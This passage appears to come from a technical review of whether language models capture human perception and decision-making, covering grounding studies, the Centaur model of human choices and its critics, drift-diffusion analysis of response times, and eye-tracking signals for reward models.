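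The comparison used 320 nouns, half for objects and half for events. It tested the models against people's ratings of each noun on 48 aspects of experience, such as brightness, hand action and unpleasantness, and against fMRI recordings of 36 people reading the nouns. The method of comparing distances was the same one Xu and colleagues used. Against the ratings, SimCSE scored 0.52, MCSE 0.45 and CLAP only 0.03, while BERT itself did best, at 0.53. The text-only models also matched the brain recordings better than their counterparts with images. For the more concrete words alone, the difference was smaller but didn't disappear.

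These results probably reflect the training method more than the effect of pictures. MCSE learned to match whole captions with whole images, and Bavaresco and Fernández suggest that further training on whole sentences may have weakened BERT's representations of single words. The models are also tiny by current standards.

People's ratings of these nouns on a 48-question questionnaire matched the brain recordings at 0.27, slightly better than any of the models. BERT, which was trained on billions of words, came closest at 0.23.

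Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Align Better with Humans than LLMs Do during Natural Reading?*, used larger models and whole sentences. They compared three language models with about 7 billion parameters (Qwen2, DeepSeek and Mistral), each with a vision-language model built from it. All six received only text. The human data came from 52 people who read 148 sentences from science and technology articles in a scanner that also tracked their eye movements.

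When a language model processes a word, numbers called attention weights determine how much it draws on each earlier word. Wu and colleagues tested whether these weights predicted which earlier words readers looked back at. They also tested whether the weights predicted readers' brain responses about five seconds after each look back, when blood flow is expected to peak.

- **Brain responses.** Averaged over the whole cortex, none of the vision-language models differed from its text-only relative by more than about 0.001. A statistical test confirmed that the differences were smaller than 0.01, the margin the researchers had chosen as negligible.
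- **Looking back.** The vision-language versions of Qwen2 and DeepSeek predicted backward eye movements slightly but reliably better. The relative of Mistral, called Idefics2, did not.
- **Visual sentences.** For Qwen2 and DeepSeek, the vision-language versions did relatively better at predicting brain responses to sentences with more visual words. How visual a sentence was explained only 2.0% and 2.8% of the variation between sentences.

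The advantage in eye movements also appeared in a smaller pair of Qwen2 models, but the effect for visual sentences was too weak to be reliable. Idefics2 may have shown no benefit because its developers changed the original language model much less.

Even these small advantages may not have come from images. The vision-language models had trained on between 225 billion and 1.4 trillion additional tokens, including plenty of text. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that separating the effect of images from that of additional text would require training models from scratch under controlled conditions, or continuing to train existing ones on matched amounts of data. Science articles are also poorly suited to showing the benefits of visual experience.

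Wu and colleagues also describe a study whose results are more favourable to training on pictures. In *Modelling Multimodal Integration in Human Concept Processing with Vision-Language Models*, Bavaresco, Fernández and two others found that vision-language models matched brain responses to single concepts better than language models did, especially when people saw the word with a picture. When people saw the word in a sentence instead, the vision-language model Idefics2 did no better than the language model Mistral.

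The 21 models in *The Grounding Gap* include text-only Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and vision-language models of the same sizes from the same family, which allows a comparison the study did not plan. At both sizes, the text-only model scored higher in both free-listing experiments with abstract words and on the ratings, where the larger text-only model scored 0.703 and its vision-language counterpart 0.517. The vision-language models did slightly better with concrete words. This comparison is only suggestive because the models differ in more than image training, but it agrees with earlier work cited by Chlapanis and colleagues, in which visual training helped with concrete words and hardly at all with abstract ones.

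Models can predict some human judgements better from text than from video. In a study presented in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, language models given captions were the best predictors of people's social ratings of videos. The models still depended on the video indirectly, because someone or something had to pick out who was doing what to whom to write the captions, and that may be the hardest part of the judgement.

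### Which kind of gap each result suggests

Emotional content in free listing is the clearest case of knowledge that a model has but doesn't use by default. An easy test would be to ask models to include feelings where an ordinary person would, or to fine-tune them on the lists people produced for a few hundred words and test them on other words. If the models' lists then resembled people's, developers would need only different prompts or examples, not new measurements.

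Text seems to contain sensory information that weaker models fail to learn. The correlation between Llama 3.1's sensory ratings and human ratings rose from −0.161 in the 8-billion-parameter version to 0.729 in the 70-billion-parameter version, without any images. Some of this improvement may come from understanding the questionnaire better, because the negative correlation suggests that the smaller model misinterpreted the task. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes a recent study in which fine-tuning models on part of the Lancaster Norms substantially improved their sensorimotor ratings. The human ratings used for training added some new information, but the improvement suggests that a limited set of written answers can close much of the gap between model and human ratings.

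Movement is the best candidate for knowledge missing from the training data. Xu and colleagues suggest that people may rarely describe how their bodies move, or that knowledge of movement depends more on having a body. But later results don't fit either explanation neatly. Text-only Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.528 on ratings of movement and Gemma 3 12B scored 0.693, while the much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.119. If the training data simply lacked this knowledge, the smaller models shouldn't have done so well. The questionnaire had only one question about movement, and some models may have interpreted it differently from people.

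Questionnaires are a poor way to find knowledge that never enters text, because people have to put their answers into words or numbers. A reaction that someone can't report would be missing from both the human ratings and the model, so the two could still match perfectly. The comparisons with brain activity and eye movements avoid this problem, but so far they have tested reading and simple judgements about nouns, not reactions to things people care about.

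Text probably reflects differences between people, but they are hard to separate. A corpus contains sentences by people who love the smell of lilies and by people who can't stand it, usually with nothing to link one writer's opinions together. This doesn't matter for most of the studies here, because they compared models with group averages. A model could match the average rating of every word in the Lancaster Norms and still be unable to predict whether a particular person would like the smell of lilies.

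## Whether predicting people's choices recovers how they decide

Predicting what a particular person will choose is a harder test than matching an average rating, and closer to the human decision-making that Donoso wants models to reproduce. But a model can resemble human decision-makers in several ways, some of which conflict.

Suppose 100 people choose between 3 points for certain and an 80% chance of 4 points, and 70 of them take the certain points. The gamble is worth 3.2 points on average, so a model that always gambles earns more on average but agrees with only 30 people. A model that always takes the certain points agrees with 70 people but misses the 30 who gamble. A model that takes the certain points at random 70% of the time matches the group's split, but agrees with each person's choice only 58% of the time on average (0.7² + 0.3²).

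A human-like model might also need to make the same mistakes as people, such as forgetting which letter they saw two letters ago. The most demanding requirement is that the model reach its choice by the same process as a person.

### Different rules, same choices

Suppose Ann and Ben each choose between two products that four experts have rated as good (1) or bad (0). The experts are right 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of the time. Ann picks the product with more positive ratings. Ben follows the most reliable expert who rates the two products differently.

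| Problem | Ratings of product A | Ratings of product B | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 1 0 0 | 0 0 1 0 | A | A |
| 2 | 0 1 0 0 | 1 0 1 1 | B | B |
| 3 | 1 1 0 1 | 0 1 1 0 | A | A |
| New | 1 0 0 0 | 0 1 1 1 | B | A |

A model trained on Ann's answers to the first three problems might learn Ben's rule. It would then predict her answers to similar problems perfectly but get the new one wrong. Testing the model on other people who count ratings as Ann does wouldn't reveal the mistake if they answered the same three problems.

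A more varied test helps, but several rules may still fit the same choices. Someone who adds up the ratings, weighting each by the expert's reliability, would choose the same products as Ann on all four problems. To tell the two rules apart, we could add a problem in which the two most reliable experts approve of product A and the other two approve of product B. Ann would have a tie, while the person who weights the ratings would choose A.

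### Centaur

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, made the largest attempt so far to predict human choices with one model. They transcribed 160 psychology experiments, including slot-machine games, lotteries, memory tests and categorisation tasks, into plain English. The dataset, Psych-101, contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. Each transcript covers one person's whole session, including the instructions, every key they pressed and what happened after each press.

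They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on these transcripts and called the result Centaur. They used a method called QLoRA, which leaves the original model unchanged and adds small trainable matrices to its layers. If a layer multiplies its input X by a large matrix W, the new output is

Y = XW + αXL₁L₂

where L₁ and L₂ are the added matrices and α sets how much they count. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, W contains a million numbers. The added matrices, which in Centaur have an inner dimension of 8, would contain only 16,000. Across the whole model, the additions amounted to 0.15% of the original parameters. Training took about five days on a single graphics processor and rewarded the model only for predicting people's responses, not the rest of the transcript.

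Centaur takes only text as input, but it was fine-tuned on laboratory records of what people did. Few of those people would have written down that they pressed C, lost 8 points and switched to B. The medium of the data is therefore a separate question from its source, and recorded behaviour can add information to ordinary writing even when a model accepts only text.

Centaur provides much less evidence about perception. Binz and colleagues included only experiments that they could put into words without losing much information, and they acknowledge that this biases their dataset, Psych-101, against experiments that need pictures or sounds. A model could therefore do very well on Psych-101 even if text left out most of what people perceive.

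### How well it predicted

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the other 10%. They compared it with the original Llama and with 14 cognitive and statistical models, most of which psychologists had designed for particular kinds of task. They scored each model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual choice, averaged over all choices. Lower scores are better, and random guessing between two options scores 0.69.

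| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning questions | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

A model that always gave the actual choice a probability of about 64% would score 0.44, and one that always gave it about 57% would score 0.56. Centaur beat the cognitive models in all but one of the experiments where Binz and colleagues could compare them. Versions of Llama that other developers had fine-tuned for reasoning or following instructions predicted people's choices no better than the original Llama, so the improvement came from the behavioural data and not from fine-tuning as such.

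The cognitive models were at a disadvantage, though, because each used one set of parameters for everybody and could not adjust to an unusually cautious person. Centaur could infer caution from the person's earlier choices in the transcript. In the test with three slot machines, the cognitive model also had to use parameters fitted to a game with two.

Centaur again predicted people better than Llama did in six further experiments from outside Psych-101, on subjects such as moral dilemmas and economic games, though in one the difference was too small to be reliable.

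Binz and colleagues also let Centaur play some of the games itself, feeding its own choices back in instead of a person's. This is a harder test because an early mistake affects everything after it. In one slot-machine game, Centaur earned 54.1 points on average, and people earned 52.8.

Another game, the two-step task, was designed to separate two ways of learning. The player picks one of two spaceships, each of which usually flies to a particular planet, and then asks an alien there for treasure. A player who finds treasure after an unusual flight can pick the same spaceship again, or work out that the other one flies to that planet more often and switch to it. Some people do the first, some the second, and some a mixture. Centaur's simulated players showed the same range, so it had learned more than the behaviour of an average participant.

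### Response times and brain activity

People usually take longer to respond when they are less certain what to do. Binz and colleagues measured this uncertainty by the entropy of each model's predictions. The entropy is 1 bit if a model gives two options equal probability, and about 0.47 bits if it gives them 90% and 10%. They extracted nearly four million response times from the experiments and tested how well each model's entropies explained them. A statistical model using Centaur's entropies accounted for 87% of the variation, compared with 77% for the cognitive models and 75% for Llama.

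The differences between these figures are more informative than the 87%, which also includes any baseline differences the statistical model allows for, such as some people being slower than others. Still, Centaur was never trained on response times. If a model of choices can partly predict when people hesitate, some of the hesitation missing from a preference label, like Tom's, may be recoverable from other people's choices.

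The brain evidence is harder to interpret. Binz and colleagues used fMRI recordings of 94 people who each made 300 choices in the two-step task. They fitted a linear formula that predicted activity in each brain region from a model's internal activity, then tested it on a part of the session left out of the fitting. Centaur's internal activity predicted the recordings better than Llama's, and both did much better than a cognitive model.

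The most accurate predictions were for the left motor cortex, which controls the right hand, the one participants used to press the buttons. Binz and colleagues suggest that this may simply reflect how well Centaur predicts choices. If so, this part of the match provides no information beyond which button the person pressed. But Centaur's predictions were also better than Llama's in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the ventral striatum, where earlier studies had found signals of unexpected reward. In a second dataset, from five people reading sentences, fine-tuning raised the correlation by only 0.007.

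### Predictions without the task

People often repeat their previous key press, and a model can use this to improve its predictions without any information about the task, such as whether the keys stand for slot machines, lotteries or trees. If someone repeats 80% of the time, a model that always assigns an 80% probability to a repeat would score 0.50, better than the cognitive models' overall average of 0.56.

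*Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, a preprint by Xie and Zhu, argues that much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns of this kind. Centaur beat the cognitive models even when Xie and Zhu gave it no description of the task. When they removed the history of choices instead, it did worse than the cognitive models on some tasks.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested this on the four tasks where Centaur's predictions had been best. They changed the transcripts in three ways:

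- **No instructions.** They removed the description of the task but kept the record of what the participant saw, pressed and won. Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks.
- **Misleading instructions.** They replaced the description with an order to output J every time, whatever else the text contained. Centaur did not follow it, and again beat the cognitive models on all four tasks.
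- **Only the key presses.** They removed everything except the sequence of keys. Centaur still beat the cognitive models on two tasks out of four.

Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues. The test with only key presses supports this best, because the cognitive models had information about the task and Centaur had none. The other two tests are weaker evidence. In a gardening task, for example, the remaining text still showed that the participant had rejected a tree and would have gained 50 points by accepting it, which is enough for most readers to work out the game. The misleading instruction also conflicted with the record below it, in which the participant kept pressing other keys. Centaur was trained to predict participants' choices, so it was sensible to ignore the instruction.

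In all four tasks, Centaur also predicted people's choices best when it had the original text, so it does use information about the task. Liu and Ding chose these tasks because Centaur's advantage in them was unusually large, so they may not be typical.

Binz and colleagues' own analysis supports part of this criticism. In two experiments, one on choosing between lotteries and one on choosing between a smaller reward now and a larger one later, they estimated a ceiling on how predictable people are when each choice is treated separately. Centaur exceeded this ceiling, which they attribute to patterns across successive choices. When they prompted Centaur with one choice at a time, it only matched the cognitive models and reached about half the ceiling. Access to earlier choices accounts for most of Centaur's advantage in these experiments. Predicting the effects of repetition and mood, though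 they are part of human behaviour, reveals little about how someone weighs one lottery against another.

Musslick (2025) compared Centaur's predictions with the behaviour it generates in three tasks, including a slot-machine game in which the better machine changes. Centaur predicted people's next choices well, but the behaviour it generated differed systematically from theirs. This matters for simulating people, because the model must then work without a person's earlier choices as input.

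The researchers who built Centaur had not responded to questions about Liu and Ding's results when Live Science published *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* In it, Chris Burr, a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute who took no part in either study, said that the wider research programme "is not refuted" but that the burden of proof had shifted. That seems fair. Findings from four tasks cannot overturn Centaur's results on new participants and new experiments, but those results need repeating with the history of choices removed.

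### Human limits

People forget, tire, and need time to think, and their decisions depend partly on these limits. *Centaur: A model without a theory*, by Bowers and colleagues, argues that Centaur lacks even the most basic of them and so behaves implausibly when an experimenter makes simple changes to a task. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, the group found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's.

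This is compatible with good predictions on Psych-101, which includes tests of how many digits people can remember. A model can learn how often people make mistakes on lists of a certain length while still having access to the whole list. We would then have no reason to expect it to fail as people do on lists much longer than any in its training data.

Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, add that Centaur could as easily learn behaviour that no human shows, such as remembering long lists better than short ones. They prefer older cognitive theories, which rule this out by specifying how memory works. Centaur also has no theory of how long each mental step takes. In the entropy analysis, uncertainty was related to recorded response times, but Centaur itself doesn't take longer over a difficult choice.

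Binz and colleagues found that Centaur predicted people's moves in a social game with 64% accuracy, but an artificial player's with only 35%. Human participants had shown a similar difference. This shows that the trained model is tuned to people, but it doesn't answer Orr and colleagues' point that the same method would have worked on other data.

Orr and colleagues also object to the model's size relative to its data, since Llama has 70 billion parameters and Psych-101 has only about 10 million choices. This comparison overstates the problem, because fine-tuning adjusted only the added matrices, which have roughly 105 million parameters (0.15% of Llama's total), or about ten per choice. That is still a lot, but the tests on new participants should have exposed simple memorising.

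Their most useful suggestion is to give people the written account of a go/no-go task that Centaur receives and ask them to respond, which nobody has done. In the original task, people must press a key quickly when they see one signal and hold back when they see another. If people responded differently to the written version, Centaur would be reproducing responses to an experience that its input doesn't contain. The comparison would help show what text leaves out of a task.

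### Models as stand-ins for participants

Some researchers want to use ordinary language models, without Centaur's special training, in place of people in surveys and experiments. The Psych-101 results are not encouraging for precise predictions, since the original Llama scored slightly worse overall than the cognitive models. Binz and colleagues also note that people explore by trying an option because they know little about it, and that many language models fail to do this.

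In 2024 Ryan Liu, Thomas Griffiths and colleagues compared several models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, with a large collection of people's choices between gambles. The models' simulations and predictions of people's choices were closer to expected-value theory than the choices people actually made. The models tended to predict that people would take the gamble with the higher average payoff. Later models may be better at this, but improving their arithmetic won't help them predict people who choose without calculating expected values.

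*Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) tested a range of models with questionnaires from psychology, economics and game theory. The models were more inclined to cooperate than people, and their behaviour varied less. These differences could make a simulated group look much more harmonious than a real one.

In *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research*, Lin (2024) says such differences likely arise because developers fine-tune models to be accurate and helpful, not to resemble an average person. Lin also warns that wording changes people would barely notice can alter a model's response, and recommends checking any simulated result against human data.

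Fine-tuning on human behaviour reduces some of these differences. Centaur was closer to people than Llama was on all ten behavioural measures tested, such as willingness to wait for a larger reward, though only five of the changes were statistically reliable. The fine-tuning did not lower the model's scores on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic.

Predicting a specific person's answers is harder. A "digital twin" is a model that receives one person's background and earlier answers and is used to predict their answers to new questions. In 2025 Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues ran 19 studies with a US panel and digital twins of its members. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between people's answers and their twins' averaged only about 0.2, and the twins' answers varied less than people's. People don't always repeat their own answers, so even a perfect twin's correlation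 would be below 1, but this inconsistency alone is unlikely to explain such a low figure.

Some evidence suggests that behavioural records would help more than background information. *Turning large language models into cognitive models*, an earlier paper by Binz and Schulz, reports that models fine-tuned on experiments contain the information needed to model individual participants. Centaur can also adjust to a person as their session goes on. But Psych-101 contains no systematic information about people's age, personality or income, and most of its participants come from Western, educated and wealthy populations. It also cannot show whether a person who is cautious in a slot-machine game will be cautious about a medical treatment.

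### From prediction to explanation

A good predictor can still help researchers find out how people decide. Binz and colleagues showed this with an experiment like Ann and Ben's, in which people chose between products using ratings from four experts. They first asked DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to explain participants' choices. One of its explanations was that people count the positive ratings and follow the most reliable expert only to break a tie.

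The researchers turned this into a formula and measured its fit by AIC, a score that penalises extra parameters and where lower is better. The formula scored 181.7, better than the three rules in the original study but far behind Centaur's 72.5. They then looked at the ten choices where Centaur had the largest advantage, and found that people had picked a product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert favoured it. A new formula that took a weighted average of the two rules matched Centaur with a score of 71.7, and a person can read it.

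This is probably the best use of Centaur for understanding decisions. Its predictions showed that the first explanation had missed something, and where to look for it. But the researchers revised the formula after inspecting choices from the same experiment, so the revised formula needs testing on new participants.

Even a formula that predicts every choice may not describe how people decided. Ben checks the most reliable expert and stops as soon as that expert prefers one product. Suppose Cal reads all four ratings and adds them up with weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Each weight is larger than all the later ones combined, so a less reliable expert can never outvote a more reliable one. If neither makes a mistake, Ben and Cal will choose the same product in every problem of this kind. Binz and colleagues used these weights to represent Ben's rule.

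We could never tell the two men apart by collecting more of their product choices or by modeling those choices better. They differ in how many ratings they read, how much they have to keep in mind and, most likely, how long they take to decide.

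## What response times and eye movements add to a choice

We could probably tell Ben and Cal apart by how long they take to respond. Response time is the easiest implicit signal to collect, since any annotation website can record it without asking people to do anything extra.

A long response time is hard to interpret. Tom's two minutes could reflect a weak preference, caution or slow reading. Psychologists have a model that, at least in theory, separates weak preference from caution.

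### The drift-diffusion model

In the drift-diffusion model, a person accumulates evidence about two options until they have enough to decide. The running total starts at zero. If they value A more than B, the total drifts upwards at an average rate v, while random noise pushes it up and down. They choose A if the total reaches a, and B if it reaches −a. The rate v represents strength of preference, and the distance a represents caution, since a careful person waits for more evidence.

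If we fix the noise at one unit, the formulas are

P(A) = 1/(1+exp(−2av))

mean decision time = (a/v)·tanh(av)

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1 as av grows. The first formula is the Bradley-Terry formula, with 2av in place of the difference in scores. A reward model that learns only from clicks is therefore estimating strength multiplied by caution, and has no way to separate the two.

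Suppose Mara and Tom judge the same pair of answers many times.

| | Caution (a) | Strength (v) | Chooses A | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mara | 1 | 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| Tom | 2 | 0.25 | 73% | 3.70 |

They both choose A 73% of the time, but Tom takes four times as long. We can recover his v and a from his choices and response times together. If A counts as +1 and B as −1, his average choice is 0.46, and dividing this by his average time gives v/a = 0.125. Choosing A 73% of the time gives av = 0.5. Multiplying these two results gives v² = 0.0625, so v is 0.25 and a is 2.

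This works only with averages. Mara's individual decision times would have a standard deviation of about 0.74, nearly as large as their mean, so one quick click from her would show very little.

The model also fixes the noise at one unit for everybody. Someone with twice Mara's drift, twice her caution and twice her noise would produce the same choices and times. Response times can therefore show how strong a person's preference is relative to their own noise, but not whether Mara cares more than Tom. A developer needs that comparison between people to weigh a mild majority against a passionate minority.

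### When the usual choice is the wrong guide

Choices alone can mislead even about which option someone prefers. For example, the earlier 60–40 split between raters could also occur within one person, who values A 1 unit above B on 60% of occasions and B 5 units above A on the other 40%. This person usually chooses A but values B more on average. No number of choices can rule this out unless we assume something about how the person's valuations are distributed.

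*Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) proves that response times can replace that assumption. The proof instead assumes that people decide faster when they feel a larger difference between the options at that moment, and it takes a person's true preference to be the average of these momentary differences. If a person chooses A at least as often as B within every possible time limit, they value A at least as much as B on average.

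People choose faster when they feel a larger difference between the options, so a short time limit includes only choices with large differences, and a longer limit adds those with smaller ones. If A leads at every limit, differences above any given size favour A at least as often as B, so the average difference can't favour B. In the example, the fastest choices are all for B, but A leads once the slow choices are counted. Neither option leads at every limit, so we can't conclude which one the person prefers.

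Standard drift-diffusion models always meet the condition. In the version above, choices of A and choices of B take equally long on average, so the more frequent choice is the preferred one, and response times add information only about how strong the preference is. In a 2018 working version, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues add that if the noise is symmetric, response times can reveal preferences between pairs of options that the data don't include.

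Applying this to a crowd of annotators would require response time to vary with preference strength in the same way for all of them. If the people who prefer B happen to be fast readers, their short response times will look like strong preferences.

### Simulated stopwatches

In *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on a bandit problem, in which a program repeatedly picks two options to show a person and has a limited total time to find the person's favourite. They give the example of an online shop whose customers skip nearly every product. A customer who skips one product instantly and another after a pause probably dislikes the first more, which the skips alone don't show.

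Their program divides the average choice by the average response time for each pair and fits a linear formula to the results. To test it, they took three datasets of people's choices and response times, fitted a drift-diffusion model to each participant, and used the fitted models to simulate responses to the program's queries. The program consistently misidentified the favourite less often when it used times as well as choices. Telling it how much of each response time was spent on things other than deciding made little difference.

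Developers usually train reward models on comparisons they already have, rather than having a bandit program choose the questions. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) extends the method to existing comparisons and to neural networks. Its formulas also allow a rough calculation of how much recording response times helps. The table assumes many repeated choices between the same two options, with the parameter *a* fixed at 1.

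| Strength (v) | Chooses A | Mean decision time | One timed choice is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 | 1.2 untimed choices |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 | 6.8 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 | 34 |

Response times help most when people nearly always choose the same option, because the choices alone then give little information about how strong the preference is. They add almost nothing for close pairs, where annotators waver most.

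In practice each pair of answers may get only one judgement, so a model has to estimate the average time from other pairs. Mistakes in this estimate then distort the preferences. If Mara's true strength is 0.5 but the model overestimates her average time by 20%, dividing her average choice by that time gives 0.42. Sawarni and colleagues reduce the problem by training the reward model to minimise

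(Y − (T − t̂)·r̂ − r·t̂)²

Here Y is the choice (+1 or −1), T is the recorded time, t̂ is the estimated average time, r̂ is a rough first estimate of the preference, and r is the final estimate. With the same 20% mistake in t̂ and a first estimate of 0.45, the final estimate is 0.49. The remaining error is proportional to the product of the mistakes in t̂ and r̂, so it is small when both are fairly small.

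The paper's most realistic experiment used about 500,000 computer-generated images. An existing model scored each image, and the drift-diffusion formulas generated the choices and response times. The new method estimated the scores much more accurately than ordinary training. But the experiment used no human response times, so it shows only how useful they would be if people behaved exactly as the drift-diffusion model predicts.

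The method also assumes that everyone has the same preferences and, in its main version, the same level of caution. If caution varies, the method estimates v/a. Mara's preference is twice as strong as Tom's, but her ratio is 0.5 and his is 0.125, so her preference looks four times as strong.

### Reading, length and lunch

People choosing between snacks or pictures in a laboratory take a few seconds, and they may spend most of that time deciding. Comparing two chatbot answers takes much longer, and people may spend most of that time reading. If each answer has 300 words, someone who reads 300 words a minute needs two minutes to read both, and someone who reads 200 a minute needs three. That extra minute could easily hide a difference of several seconds in how long they took to decide.

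Models of response time allow for this with a "non-decision time", which covers taking in the options before weighing them. Researchers often treat it as constant for pictures, but Sawarni and colleagues acknowledge that in language tasks it may depend on the text. It is also hard to say when reading ends. Tom may have been leaning towards A before he had finished B, and he read both answers twice, presumably as part of making up his mind.

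Length is a particular problem because annotators often prefer longer answers. A model given raw response times may learn only that slow judgements involve long answers, which it could have learned from word counts. Developers could subtract the annotator's usual time for texts of that length from each response time and use the difference. This removes much of the effect of reading speed and length, but it may also remove some of the hesitation if people hesitate more over longer answers.

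Distraction can still distort response times. An annotator who takes a phone call while comparing two answers can look like someone who can't decide. Li and colleagues list crowdworkers' varying attention as a limitation of their method and suggest using eye tracking to filter out unreliable times. That would help, but response times would no longer be free to collect, which is their main advantage.

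The simulations leave all of this out, so recorded times for language-model answers are a much harder test. Kaufmann and colleagues found that annotation times in MultiPref were a poor guide to strength of preference, which is less encouraging than the simulated results. But those times also included work on the rest of the form, so a cleaner measurement might still work.

### What an eye tracker records

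A response time is one number for the whole judgement, while an eye tracker shows how a reader spent that time. Each rest of the eyes on a word is called a fixation and lasts a fraction of a second. Researchers usually summarise fixations for each word:

- First fixation duration is the length of the first rest on the word.
- Total reading time adds up all the rests on it, including later visits.
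- The number of fixations counts those rests.
- Go-past time runs from the first rest on the word until the reader moves on to its right, and includes any looking back before that.
- The proportion of readers who looked at the word at all is a measure for a group.

If Tom looks at "overthinking" for 0.2 seconds, reads on, and later looks back at it for 0.3 seconds, his first fixation on the word lasts 0.2 seconds and his total reading time for it is 0.5 seconds. He might have looked back because the word annoyed him or because he had lost his place.

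*Seeing Eye to AI*, by Lopez-Cardona and colleagues, introduces GazeReward, a system that adds such measures to a reward model. A separate model receives the prompt and the answer and predicts how long people would look at each word, so no eye movements are recorded at this stage. A small neural network then converts these predictions into the same format as the reward model's internal representation of the text. The researchers either placed the converted predictions before the text or added them to each word's representation. The rest of the training follows the usual Bradley-Terry method.

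They tried two gaze predictors and several combinations of measures, and compared each resulting model with a reward model that received only the text. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the model scored the preferred answer higher. OASST1 contains volunteers' rankings of answers, and HelpSteer2 contains annotators' ratings.

| Starting model | OASST1, text only | OASST1, with predicted gaze | HelpSteer2, text only | HelpSteer2, with predicted gaze |
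|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 65.9 | 68.9–70.2 | 54.7 | 58.5–62.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 65.5 | 68.3–71.5 | 53.3 | 57.9–62.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 66.3 | 67.6–71.0 | 54.1 | 56.0–58.7 |

Every version with predicted gaze beat its text-only counterpart, but the text-only models were weak. On HelpSteer2 they did only slightly better than guessing, and on RewardBench they scored between 41.2% and 50.9%, where guessing would give 50%. Predicted gaze raised the RewardBench scores to between 52.5% and 60.5%, still far below the 94.1 that HelpSteer2-Preference achieved with better labels and no gaze. The test sets were also small, with 416 pairs for OASST1 and 364 for HelpSteer2.

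### How a function of the text can help

The improvement is puzzling, because the gaze predictor receives nothing except the text. If x is the text, g(x) the predicted gaze and V the annotator's preference, then

I(V; x, g(x)) = I(V; x)

GazeReward's predicted reading times can't contain any information about the preference that isn't already in the text. They also don't depend on the annotator, so they would be identical for Mara and Tom and can't reveal anything about Tom's hesitation.

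A function of the input can still make learning easier. If a program has to predict the price of carpets from their length and width, adding a column for area gives it no new information, but a simple program with few examples will do better with that column. Predicted gaze may work the same way. The predictor learned which words readers tend to dwell on from other people's recorded eye movements, while the reward model had only about 6,000 pairs to learn anything similar from. If this is the explanation, the benefit should shrink as the number of preference labels grows.

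The gaze version also had an additional network and additional inputs, and either could have improved training regardless of what the inputs meant. The text-only comparison doesn't test this. A better comparison would keep the same network but feed it shuffled gaze predictions, or just the length of each word. Word length could plausibly explain the gain because people look longer at longer words.

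The features are rough even as predictions of how people read. One of the two predictors was trained on about 800 sentences, with eye movements from people reading ordinary text rather than choosing between a chatbot's answers.

### Twenty-four readers

For *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) recorded the eye movements of 24 people as they chose between answers to a prompt. Participants read and rated two answers in turn, then picked the better one. Each person did this for 30 prompts, and up to three people read the same answers. The researchers averaged the measurements for each answer across its readers and compared 326 pairs of answers.

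People spent slightly longer per word on the rejected answers. The table gives the average difference within a pair, divided by the standard deviation of those differences. The last two columns show the same analysis with gaze predicted by one of the GazeReward predictors. "Unanimous" refers to the 107 pairs on which all readers agreed.

| Measure per word | Recorded, all pairs | Recorded, unanimous | Predicted, all pairs | Predicted, unanimous |
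|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total reading time | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.09* |
| First fixation duration | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.19* |
| Number of fixations | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.06* | 0.01* |

*Not statistically significant.

These effects are small. If the differences follow a bell curve, a value of 0.20 means the rejected answer took longer per word in about 58% of pairs. Knowing which answer took longer would then provide about 0.02 bits of information about which was rejected. Combining several measures, or looking at particular words, might provide more.

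Recorded and predicted gaze differed most when the readers agreed, which is where a useful signal should be clearest. In those cases, the recorded differences in total reading time and number of fixations grew, while the predicted ones shrank almost to nothing. This is some evidence that real eye movements contain information that the predictor misses, though 107 pairs is a small sample.

The biggest problem is again length. The chosen answers were consistently longer, and people may skim long answers, which would reduce the time per word whether or not they like them. Word length can't explain the result, because the chosen answers also had slightly longer words, which normally take more time to read. The researchers did not separate the effect of preference from that of answer length, so the eye-movement data may partly reflect length, which can be measured from the text alone.

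The labels came from the original OASST1 volunteers, not from the people whose eyes were tracked, so the comparison tests whether one person's gaze is related to other people's preferences. To recover what a click leaves out, researchers need to know whether a reader's gaze reveals more about that reader's own judgement than their click does. The dataset includes the readers' choices, so researchers could use it to examine this.

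Lopez-Cardona and colleagues report that in 2024 Samuel Kiegeland and others used recorded gaze to create preference pairs for training with direct preference optimization, but only for the narrow task of controlling a text's sentiment.

### Spreading attention over neighbouring words

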